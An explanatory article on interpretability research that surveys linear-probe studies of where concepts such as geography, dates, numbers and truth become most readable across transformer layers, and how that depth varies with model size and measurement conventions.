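# At what depth are concepts most linearly readable in language models, and does the depth change with model size?

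## What does it mean for a concept to be most readable at a certain depth?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. Each layer passes its results to the next as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to these activations, without changing the model, to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or where a city is. Researchers usually fit one probe per layer, and a concept is most readable at the layer whose probe scores best on new examples. The depth of that layer is its position in the stack. Researchers mostly give it as a fraction of the total number of layers, so that a 12-layer model can be compared with an 80-layer one.

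### One sentence inside a transformer

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", swapping in other cities and countries to produce true and false statements. A model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This one has about eight, and the last is the full stop. A lookup table then gives each token a vector, called its embedding. As *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes, the vectors then pass through a series of blocks, or layers. Each of the model's L layers consists of attention followed by a feedforward network. After the last layer, a final step turns the result into a prediction of the next token.

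A layer does not replace the vector at a token position. It computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result. The running total is the residual stream. After layer k it equals

hₖ = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ

where h₀ is the embedding and the Δs are the outputs of the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Anything a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

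Attention is the part of a layer that carries information from one token position to another. The full stop's embedding is the same vector whether the country is France or Spain, so at depth 0 a probe there can do no better than chance. Attention then copies information about "Paris" and "France" into the stream at that position. In models of this kind, attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the whole statement is available only at its end, which is where Marks and Tegmark took their activations.

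Before a linear probe can read truth, some layer has to combine the city and country nonlinearly and add a component for whether they match. Copying alone is not enough. Suppose the stream at the full stop were just the sum of one part for the city and one part for the country. Any linear score would then be a number for the city plus a number for the country. Paris–France and Madrid–Spain would have the same combined score as Paris–Spain and Madrid–France, because both totals add the same four numbers. No choice of weights could therefore score both true statements above both false ones.

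Readability therefore depends on the form of the information as well as its content. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced this kind of probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and used information theory to make this point. A later layer computes its activations from those of an earlier one, so it cannot contain more information about the input, but it can hold that information in a more usable form. They compare a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but a person could recognize the lion only from the picture. In a transformer, this limit applies to all token positions taken together. The vector at a single position can still gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions.

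### The probe

For a yes-or-no property the usual probe is logistic regression. It takes the activation vector h from one layer, at one token position, and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where p is the estimated probability of "yes". Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to fit labelled examples. (With more than two classes, a matrix replaces w and a softmax replaces σ, which is the form Alain and Bengio used.) The fitting problem is convex, so there are no local minima to get stuck in. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, use logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, on the last token of the prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, such a probe has 3,584 weights, which is tiny beside the seven billion parameters of the model.

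Latitude is a number, and numbers call for regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of place names through models and took the residual stream at the last token of each name. Put those vectors in the rows of a matrix A and the true coordinates in a matrix Y. Ridge regression then picks the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

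and the solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY. The constant λ sets the price of large weights. Gurnee and Tegmark tuned it by cross-validation inside the training data.

A difference-of-means probe needs no fitting procedure. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing, and they explain how it can disagree with logistic regression. If truth lies along one direction in activation space, and the statements also vary along an unrelated direction that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. This helps it classify the data at hand, but its weights no longer point along the truth direction, while the difference of means still does. In their tests, the two probes classified about equally well, but altering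 activations along the difference-of-means direction changed the model's output more.

### Scoring a probe

A probe's score on its own training examples doesn't show whether a concept is linearly readable. A linear classifier over d dimensions can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, unless the points are specially arranged. With 4,096 dimensions and a thousand statements, a probe without a penalty on its weights could fit random labels perfectly at nearly every layer. Linear decodability therefore means the probe's score on held-out examples, which it was not trained on. Wu and Wei keep a fixed test set of 36,000 examples for each of their tasks.

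Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe gets right. With equal numbers of true and false statements, random guessing gives 0.5 on average. For regression, such as predicting latitude, the common score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations of the labels from their mean. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the mean, and it can be negative on new data.

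AUROC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between "true" and "false", so it suits difference-of-means probes, which come without one. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, large improvements near that limit look small. A move from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the number of wrongly ordered pairs but is barely visible on a plot. Wu and Wei therefore plot probe error, 1 − AUROC, on a log scale, which can show differences between layers that are hard to see in AUROC.

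### Depth as a share of the network

A layer sweep trains and tests one probe at every layer. The layer with the best held-out score is the peak layer. Its relative depth is its layer number divided by L, the number of layers, so the embedding is at 0 and the last layer is at 1. Layer numbering varies between papers, so reported depths may not be directly comparable.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) number a model's L layers from 0 and divide a layer's number by L − 1 to get its relative depth. To find the layer at a given relative depth, they multiply that depth by L − 1 and round down. In a 28-layer model, 60% depth gives 0.6 × 27 = 16.2, which rounds down to layer 16, the seventeenth layer.

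Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, counts layers from 1 and divides by L, but takes the residual stream as it enters each layer, so layer 1 is the embedding, before any attention has run. The documentation for TransformerLens, a software library for this sort of work, lists separate names for the stream entering a block and the stream leaving it (*TransformerBridge Model Structure*). Using one stream instead of the other shifts every result by one layer.

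Many people run open models with Hugging Face's software, whose list of hidden states has one entry for the embedding output and one for each layer, according to the documentation page *BERT*. A 28-layer model therefore yields 29 entries. If the hidden states and the layers are both numbered from zero, hidden state 18 is the output of the eighteenth layer, but layer 18 is the nineteenth layer.

Here is the same vector, the residual stream as it leaves the eighteenth of 28 layers, under each convention:

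| Convention | Label | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Count from 1, divide by L, read the output of the layer | 18 | 18/28 = 0.643 |
| Count from 0, divide by L − 1 (Odonnat and colleagues) | 17 | 17/27 = 0.630 |
| Embedding as entry 0 (Hugging Face), divide by L | 18 | 18/28 = 0.643 |
| Count from 1, divide by L, read the input of the layer (Manek) | 19 | 19/28 = 0.679 |

The spread is about 0.05, somewhat more than one layer. That is small, but so are some of the differences people want to interpret. Wu and Wei found the best layer to be 18 of 28 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 19 of 28 in the 7-billion-parameter one. If two separate papers had reported those figures, the gap could have come from the numbering alone. Peaks are also harder to locate precisely in shallow models. In a 12-layer network, one layer is 0.083 of the depth, so a peak can't be located more finely than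 that.

A layer number doesn't fully specify where a concept is most readable, because each layer is a block with several points that can be probed. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points inside every block, including the outputs of the normalisation steps, the attention and the feedforward network. Across nine language models, the residual stream leaving the block was never the best of the eight. Most other studies probe the residual stream anyway, which at least keeps their results comparable.

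### The shape of the curve

In the first studies to probe networks layer by layer, probe accuracy rose with depth almost all the way through. Alain and Bengio tested image classifiers, including ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw input got 99% of validation images wrong. The error fell to 88% after the third residual block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last, rising only once along the way, by one point. Inception v3 showed much the same pattern. The regularity surprised them because the training objective applies directly only to the last layer.

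Much of that steady rise probably comes from the choice of label, because the probes predicted the same classes that the networks had learned to output. Odonnat and colleagues have since shown this effect in a vision model that they probed before and after further training on a new set of images. When the new images differed a lot from the original training data, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers before the further training but climbed towards the last layers after it. Language models learn to output the next token rather than labels such as truth or latitude, so there is little reason to expect their curves for those labels to look like those of ResNet-50.

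Early evidence about where concepts are most readable came from BERT, a 2018 Google transformer that fills in masked words. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) fitted linear probes to every layer of BERT and several other models on seventeen tasks, such as labelling parts of speech. The middle layers served the widest range of tasks in transformers, while the first layer did so in LSTMs, an older recurrent design. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey, reports wide agreement that syntax is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. In one experiment it cites, the depth of words in the syntactic tree was easiest to recover from layers 6–9 of the 12-layer version and 14–19 of the 24-layer version, or relative depths of 0.50–0.75 and 0.58–0.79. However, studies with different test suites disagreed about which layers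 were best for marking off short phrases.

Larger models of the kind behind today's chatbots have produced two other curve shapes. Gurnee and Tegmark's curves for places and dates climb smoothly through the first half of the layers and then level off. Wu and Wei's curves rise and then fall at every model size. Similarly, *Layer by Layer* (2025), a study of general text-processing tasks, reports that some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and that the best layer was often around the middle.

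No single number can summarise all of these curves. Besides the peak, researchers report the onset, the first layer where the score passes some threshold, and the extent of the plateau, the number of consecutive layers with nearly equal scores. The peak marks a definite depth only when the curve rises and then falls. On a steadily rising curve, the peak is always the last layer, so it is uninformative, but the onset may be informative. When the curve has a plateau, the onset and extent are the informative measures.

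The depth at which a concept is most readable doesn't show how much less readable it is at other depths. Consider two imaginary 20-layer models in which probe accuracy peaks at layer 12, or 60% depth. In the first, accuracy is 0.55 at layer 8, 0.92 at layer 12 and 0.70 at layer 20, so a probe on the last layer is 22 points less accurate than one on layer 12. In the second, accuracy reaches 0.91 at layer 6 and stays between 0.91 and 0.92 to the end. Any layer from 6 onwards works about equally well, and a different set of test sentences might well move the peak to layer 8 or layer 19.

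Real curves can be flatter still. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed a 16-layer model for the difference between morally loaded sentences and neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". After only 4,000 training steps, accuracy averaged about 95% across all sixteen layers. One layer will still have the highest accuracy in such data, but which one it is means very little. Reblitz-Richardson also defines "encoding depth" as the onset layer, where accuracy reaches 0.6, divided by the number of layers. This can be far lower than the relative depth of the peak in the same model, so it is important to check which of the two a paper means by "depth".

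### Why the share matters

Probes take little compute to run, so they are attractive for monitoring models in use. But as Wu and Wei note, each new model needs its own probe, and someone has to choose the layer to attach it to. Sweeping a very large model means extracting activations at every layer and fitting a probe to each, for every concept of interest. If the best relative depth were stable, a sweep on a small model would show which layers to probe in a large one.

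Suppose the peak is at layer 18 of 28 in a small model, and a larger model has 64 layers. If the peak stays at the same fraction of the model's depth, it will be at layer 41 in the larger model. If the model needs a fixed number of steps to work out the concept, the peak will stay at layer 18. If the peak stays ten layers from the output, it will be at layer 54. Even a rough sweep across layers could distinguish these cases, provided the curve has a real peak.

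Early work on BERT gave some support to the idea of a constant relative depth. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) compared the 12-layer and 24-layer versions and found that the layers most important for a given linguistic task sat at roughly the same relative position in both. Their probes used a weighted mix of layers rather than testing each layer separately, partly because information about a phrase may be spread over several layers and a probe on just one would miss some of it. Two sizes of one model, both small by present standards, are also weak evidence for a general rule.

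## At what depth can places and dates be read?

In most of the models tested, the readability of places and dates has no sharp peak and stays about the same from around half depth onwards. Gurnee and Tegmark found this by testing every layer of nine models. Three were versions of Meta's Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The other six came from Pythia, a family of open research models, and ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

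### Six sets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark built their world set from towns, natural features and buildings in DBpedia, a database that draws on Wikipedia. They dropped any place whose article had fewer than 5,000 views over three years. They compiled a similar set for the United States. Their New York set comes from the city's list of points of interest, such as schools, churches and public housing, and most of these places are obscure.

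The other three sets are about time. The probe predicts the year of death for historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, the release date for songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the publication date for New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020.

The model receives only a name, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". The date isn't in the text, so it has to come from what the model learned in training. Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a creator's works in either the probe's training data or its test data. Otherwise a probe could learn that "Queen" means the 1970s and score well on other Queen songs.

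### Larger models score higher, at about the same depth

The table gives R² on held-out names at 60% depth for the three Llama-2 models. The last column gives scores from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which later predicted the same coordinates and dates from the spelling of the names, without a language model.

| Set | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.61 |
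| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.46 |
| New York places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.45 |

Every score rises with size. The gain is small for world places, where the 7B model already does well, and larger for headlines. The shape of the curve changes much less. It levels off around the halfway point in both models, which is layer 16 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 40 of 80 in Llama-2-70B. If recalling a location took a fixed number of layers, the 70B curve would have levelled off around layer 16, about a fifth of the way up. However, "around the halfway point" is a description of plotted curves, and the sizes could easily differ by a few layers and still fit it.

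Training data also seems to affect the height of the curve. Llama-2 models scored far higher than Pythia models, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

They also tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. It gained at most about 0.02 in R² over the linear probe on any set and sometimes did worse, so by 60% depth the information is already in linear form. They report this comparison only at that depth, so it doesn't show whether a nonlinear probe reaches its plateau earlier than the linear one. If it does, that would suggest that some of the first-half layers are only putting the information into a linear form.

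### How much comes from the spelling

Garg's spelling scores are surprisingly high. The predictors used only counts of character sequences two to four letters long, and they explained 61% of the variance in world coordinates. Some names practically contain the answer: the dataset rewrites "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County". To allow for this, Garg computes the share of the remaining room that a probe fills:

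U = (R² − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the spelling score. For world places, U is 0.70 for Llama-2-7B and 0.77 for the 70B model, so most of what spelling leaves unexplained is readable from the activations. For New York the 7B probe does worse than spelling, and the 70B probe lies within the margin of error of the spelling score. Gurnee and Tegmark had read the 70B model's better New York result as a hint that large models may eventually form detailed maps of cities. Garg points out that a larger model may simply make better use of borough names and numbers in the text.

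The spelling floor is the same at every layer, so subtracting it doesn't move the plateau, but it does matter for the climb. An early layer that scores 0.5 on world places may hold nothing beyond clues from the spelling, so R² = 0.5 would be the wrong threshold for defining the onset.

### Why the climb takes several layers

Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking Llama-2-70B for the latitude and longitude before giving a place's name made little or no difference to the probe scores. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by a surprising amount. Writing the name in capitals lowered them less. The capitals probably interfere with an early step in which the model merges word fragments into a single name. Earlier evidence they cite suggests that feedforward layers in the early and middle part of the network then supply facts about the name at its last token. Both steps would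 have to finish before a probe at that token could read a location.

Representing places and dates in a linearly readable form may not require many layers. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical account of word-embedding models, which assign each word one fixed vector. Statistical patterns in text are enough to give these vectors a geometry from which a linear probe can decode places and times. A transformer's layers may therefore do more to combine the tokens of a name and retrieve information about it than to compute where the place is.

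The choice of token also matters. Probing a full stop after a headline gave notably better dates than probing the headline's last word, which suggests that the model gathers a summary of the sentence there. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model, the average correlation between probe predictions and true values was 0.74 for a bare name and 0.82 for a question such as "What is the area of Texas?". Gurnee and Tegmark found a smaller effect from asking a question, perhaps because they still probed the name itself.

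### Coordinates or country labels?

A probe could predict latitude well even if the model had no map. Suppose the model only marks which country a place is in, with one direction in activation space for each country. The probe could then compute

latitude ≈ 46 × (in France) + 40 × (in Spain) + …

and put every French place at the centre of France. The model would know countries, and the probe would have learned the geography from its labels. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection themselves. If it is right, their curves show the depth at which country membership becomes readable, which need not be the depth for coordinates.

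"Language Models Represent Space and Time" tested whether a probe locates places only by identifying their country. It left a whole country out of the probe's training data, then used the probe to locate places there. A probe that relied on country labels would have no weight for the missing country. The error is the share of names whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than the prediction for the right name, so 0.5 is guessing and lower is better. For Llama-2-70B, the error on a country's places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when that country was left out. For New York boroughs it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from guessing. The error for dates rose much less, from 0.115 to 0.119, when historical figures from one century were left out.

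When a country was left out of the probes' training data, they tended to put it in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has real spatial features, and they concede that labels for larger regions, which don't follow national borders, could produce the same result. They also held out types of entity, such as natural landmarks, to check that one direction works for all of them. In the 70B model, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places, but from 0.159 to 0.271 for songs, films and books.

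*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) adds some support for the objection on places. Its method searches for the smooth functions of position or time that a linear probe can predict best, rather than fixing latitude or release year as the target. The best-predicted function of release date was almost exactly the year, but for US places it was neither latitude nor longitude. After a rotation that favours simple patterns, many of the functions for US places picked out individual states. The evidence for a linear scale is therefore better for time than for space. The tests that hold out whole regions give one error per model, not one per layer, so we can't yet tell from them whether coordinates and region labels become readable at the same depth.

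### Did the plateau hold up?

Modell tested all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B on 17,381 of the US places and 29,503 of the songs, films and books. Predictability again rose through the first half of the layers, then levelled off. This confirms the earlier analysis, but it is not an independent replication because it used the same model and mostly the same names.

Takagi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, with new data on people and places. In Llama 3.1 8B, they tested how well a probe for birth year predicted the start of a person's career, and the reverse. Both correlations rose quickly up to layer 10 of 32 and then levelled off, at a depth of about 0.31 rather than 0.5. Part of the difference may come from their use of rank correlation, which only requires the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that rank correlation approaches its maximum with much simpler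 probes than R² does.

A smaller experiment that involves no recall of facts shows the same general pattern. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) trained a transformer on random walks on small grids and used a linear probe to predict each node's coordinates. The probe's R² rose through the early layers, levelled off around layer 7 and reached its highest value, 0.93, at layer 8.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest exception in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned three recent open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. Their probes located places most accurately near the final layer, but these probes were nonlinear. The prompt also asked for the coordinates, so the model was about to output what the probe was predicting. We would expect a late peak in that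 case, much as the photo classes ResNet-50 was trained to output were easiest to read at its last layer.

On the plateau, a date can be readable at layers where changing it has little or no effect on the model's answer. For 1,400 works, Modell added a vector for a chosen year to the residual stream at the last token of the title, one layer at a time, and measured how likely the model was to give a release date within two years of the chosen one. This worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the work's decade. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, although the date was still readable at those layers. Attention has probably already copied the date to later tokens by then, so changing it at the title no longer affects the answer.

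Gurnee and Tegmark's intervention fits this explanation. They found a neuron in layer 19 of the same model that tracks release dates, and setting it to different values changed the decade the model predicted. They set it at every token, including those after the title. So 60% depth is probably too late to change a fact by intervening only at the name, even though it is a good depth for reading the fact.

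### Numbers and written dates

When a number is written in the text, the model doesn't need to recall it, and the curves look different. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that, in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained to read a number's value at one layer also work at others. The representation changes only slightly with depth. This would produce a plateau across much of the network, because the residual stream carries the number from layer to layer.

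Longer numerals take more processing. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, gave seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters pairs of numbers such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Linear probes could read the size of each number accurately only after several layers. Probes for which number was larger became accurate later still, and stayed accurate in the higher layers. This order makes sense because a model has to work out both sizes before it can compare them. For scientific notation, the best layers for reading size were near the top.

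The comparison probes were right more than 90% of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the sizes of numbers in scientific notation become readable in layers too late for the model to use them. They support this with the finding that models with better probe scores in their first three layers also answered more accurately.

Readability can also fall from the early layers onward. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), the model has to continue number sequences. The difference between successive terms stays readable across the layers, but the last number in the sequence gradually becomes less readable. The probes had 4,096 weights, 4,500 training examples and no penalty on large weights, which makes them prone to overfitting, so the general trend is more reliable than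 the exact scores.

The most detailed figures across model sizes are for calendar dates, but they show only where dates become readable, not where they are most readable. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, trained probes to tell whether two differently formatted dates were the same day, and recorded the first layer where accuracy reached 80%. For dates from 1600 to 2010, that layer was at 50% depth in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 54% in the 1.5-billion one, 22% in the 3-billion one and 14% in the 7-billion one. They conclude that larger models piece dates together at earlier layers. But for dates from 2010 to 2025, the smallest model never reached 80%, and the other three reached it at 57%, 58% and 61%, with no sign that larger models got there earlier. A fixed threshold also favours larger models, because a model that scores higher at every layer reaches 80% earlier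 even if its accuracy levels off at the same depth.

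## At what depth can truth be read, and is it the same thing at every depth?

For simple facts, a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones within the first sixth of a model's layers. At that depth, it mostly detects whether the things named in the statement belong together, so it labels true statements containing "not" as false and false ones as true. Nearer the middle of the network, a direction that works both with and without "not" becomes stronger than the early one. Studies that look for a single best layer have placed it anywhere from a fifth of the way up to the last layer, and much of that variation comes from how they measured it.

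### Locating truth by swapping activations

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to choose where to probe. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unmarked one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada." A second prompt had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which made the last statement true. They copied the residual stream at one token and one layer of the Toronto run into the same place in the Chicago run, then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the model's answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. They repeated this for every token and layer.

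Swapping activations at three places changed the answer. One was the city name, where the activations probably just identify the city. Another was the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer and the activations already decode to words like "true". The third was the end of the statement, at "Canada" and the full stop. Those two tokens are the same in both prompts, so attention must have brought in the information that changed the answer. That information could have been a copy of the city's name, but Marks and Tegmark hypothesized that it was whether the statement was true, and they used probes to test this.

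They probed the full stop at layer 15 of 40, a relative depth of 0.375, because this was the last layer where swapping the full stop's activation still affected the output. The layer marks roughly where later tokens have finished copying information from the full stop, rather than a peak found by a layer sweep. Plots of the activations looked much the same over a wide range of middle layers. The full stop is not always the right token to probe, since in LLaMA-2-70B it carried this information for statements about cities but not for statements about the meaning of Spanish words.

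### The direction from false to true turns with depth

Marks and Tegmark plotted each layer's activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements were mixed together in the first layers and separated quickly in the early-middle layers. Statements that join two facts with "and" separated later, which makes sense because their truth depends on both halves.

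Negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", also separated into true and false in early layers, but the direction from false to true was opposite to that for plain statements. The two directions were at right angles around layer 12 and lined up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association. Paris and France are closely associated, so the plain statement is true and the negated one is false. A more abstract feature, closer to truth, would become prominent in later layers.

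Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were only detecting how likely the text was. LLaMA-2-70B tends to give false negated statements about cities higher probability than true ones (the correlation between probability and truth is −0.63), since "France" is the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind. So the truth probes were detecting more than likelihood, at least at the layers where they were trained.

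### Nine tasks of increasing difficulty

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B). The probes read the activations at the final full stop of each statement. The nine tasks range from single facts to equations with three operations. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

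| Task | What the statement claims | Where its truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | A city is in a country | Near-perfect from layer 4 |
| F1 | A city is not in a country | Early to middle layers |
| F2 | Two facts like F0, joined by "and" | Early to middle layers |
| F3 | Exactly so many of two listed cities are in a country | Early to middle layers |
| F4 | The same for five cities | Late, with AUROC of only about 0.8 |
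| F5 | Two such counts over six cities | Late |
| A1, A2, A3 | An equation with one, two or three operations is correct | Late |

A model can solve F3 without counting, by checking the two cities separately as in F2. To find out where counting starts to cause difficulty, Poulis and colleagues tested lists of three and four cities. Scores dropped with three cities and were little different with four. The longer lists require no new kind of fact, so the later onset comes from combining facts.

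Results on arithmetic show that probing only one layer can be misleading. At layer 12, the probe for one-operation equations had an AUROC of about 0.65, while the probe for simple facts was already near-perfect. By layer 25, correct and incorrect one-operation equations were clearly separated, but equations with two or three operations were still largely mixed. The harder statements are also longer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

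### A near-perfect score for the wrong concept

The most important result in this study is that the F0 probe, when applied to the negated statements of F1, ranked false statements above true ones almost every time in layers 4 to 10 (AUROC close to 0). The same probe was near-perfect on held-out statements without "not".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had proposed an explanation for this kind of failure. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They model the activation as

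h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic. The vector t_G is the polarity-invariant direction, which separates true from false in the same way whether or not the statement contains "not". The vector t_P is the polarity-dependent direction, which reverses for negated statements.

In the city statements, τ·p depends only on whether the city and country match. "Paris is in France" is true and affirmative, so τ·p = 1. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τ·p = (−1)(−1) = 1. For Paris and Australia, the product is −1 with or without "not". So t_P tracks this match, which is very close to the association feature that Marks and Tegmark suspected.

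A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, and one trained on negated statements points along t_G − t_P. If we apply the first probe to negated statements, the average score of the true ones minus the average score of the false ones is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

When t_P is longer, this is negative and the probe gets negated statements backwards. When the two are equally long, it is zero and the probe can't tell them apart on average. When t_G is longer, the probe transfers. The same formula gives the dot product of the two truth directions, so it also accounts for the turn that Marks and Tegmark saw, from opposite directions to right angles to alignment. (Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, for which the formula is only approximate.)

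Their measurements fit this account. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was shrinking. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of processing, not a general property of truth in language models. The picture can still be useful at the layer where it holds. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, a lie detector built on it recognised lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, against 79% for logistic regression.

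Truth probably takes more layers than matching because it needs an extra nonlinear step. One layer has to combine the city with the country to determine whether they match, and a later one has to combine that result with the presence or absence of "not". Polarity itself is easy to read. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of negation in multilingual models, reports that probes in the middle layers identified it perfectly.

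### Is truth unreadable in the early layers?

Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity and that the model has not yet computed truth. Both claims go a little too far. Every statement in F0 is affirmative, so a probe can't use polarity to separate true statements from false ones, though it could use whether the city matches the country. And t_G was present at layer 7, though small. Training a probe only on affirmative statements doesn't favor t_G over t_P, but a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements might find t_G even where it explains little of the variance.

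A direction fitted to affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even at a layer where truth is linearly readable. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, at layer 14 of 28. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which is nearly a complete reversal. At the same layer, the polarity-invariant direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The reversal lasted to half depth in this model, while in Llama-3.1-8B it had ended by the middle layers.

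Training on both kinds of statement is therefore the obvious remedy. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the training data, their probes did better on other negated statements. The resulting direction also had more influence on the model when added to activations for false statements. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 means that the model labels these statements true as confidently as it does true statements, the effect rose from 0.77 to 0.85 with difference-of-means probes on LLaMA-2-13B.

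The polarity-invariant direction stays readable well past the middle layers in at least one larger model. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it at layer 49 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and got an AUROC of 1.0 on affirmative and negated statements separately. The direction also worked without refitting in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 1.00 on other statements.

The choice of layer may also explain some apparent differences between models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they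 counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, and they tested each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where t_G and t_P are about equally strong, so we would expect mixed results across topics. In the weaker models, the two directions might line up at a deeper layer or not at all, and finding out would require a sweep across layers.

As a control, Bao and colleagues also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, and AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The probe can't separate the statements by itself, so it must rely on something the model learned. The control doesn't show whether that is truth or a match, because the two give the same labels on affirmative statements. A high score on held-out statements doesn't show this either if they all follow the training template.

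### The prompt changes the direction too

Adding an instruction to the prompt can also turn the truth direction, as negation does. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the probe directions were then almost at right angles to those found without the instruction. Changing the final colon to a full stop made little difference, so the last token was not responsible. When they left out "Answer", the directions stayed close to those found without any instruction.

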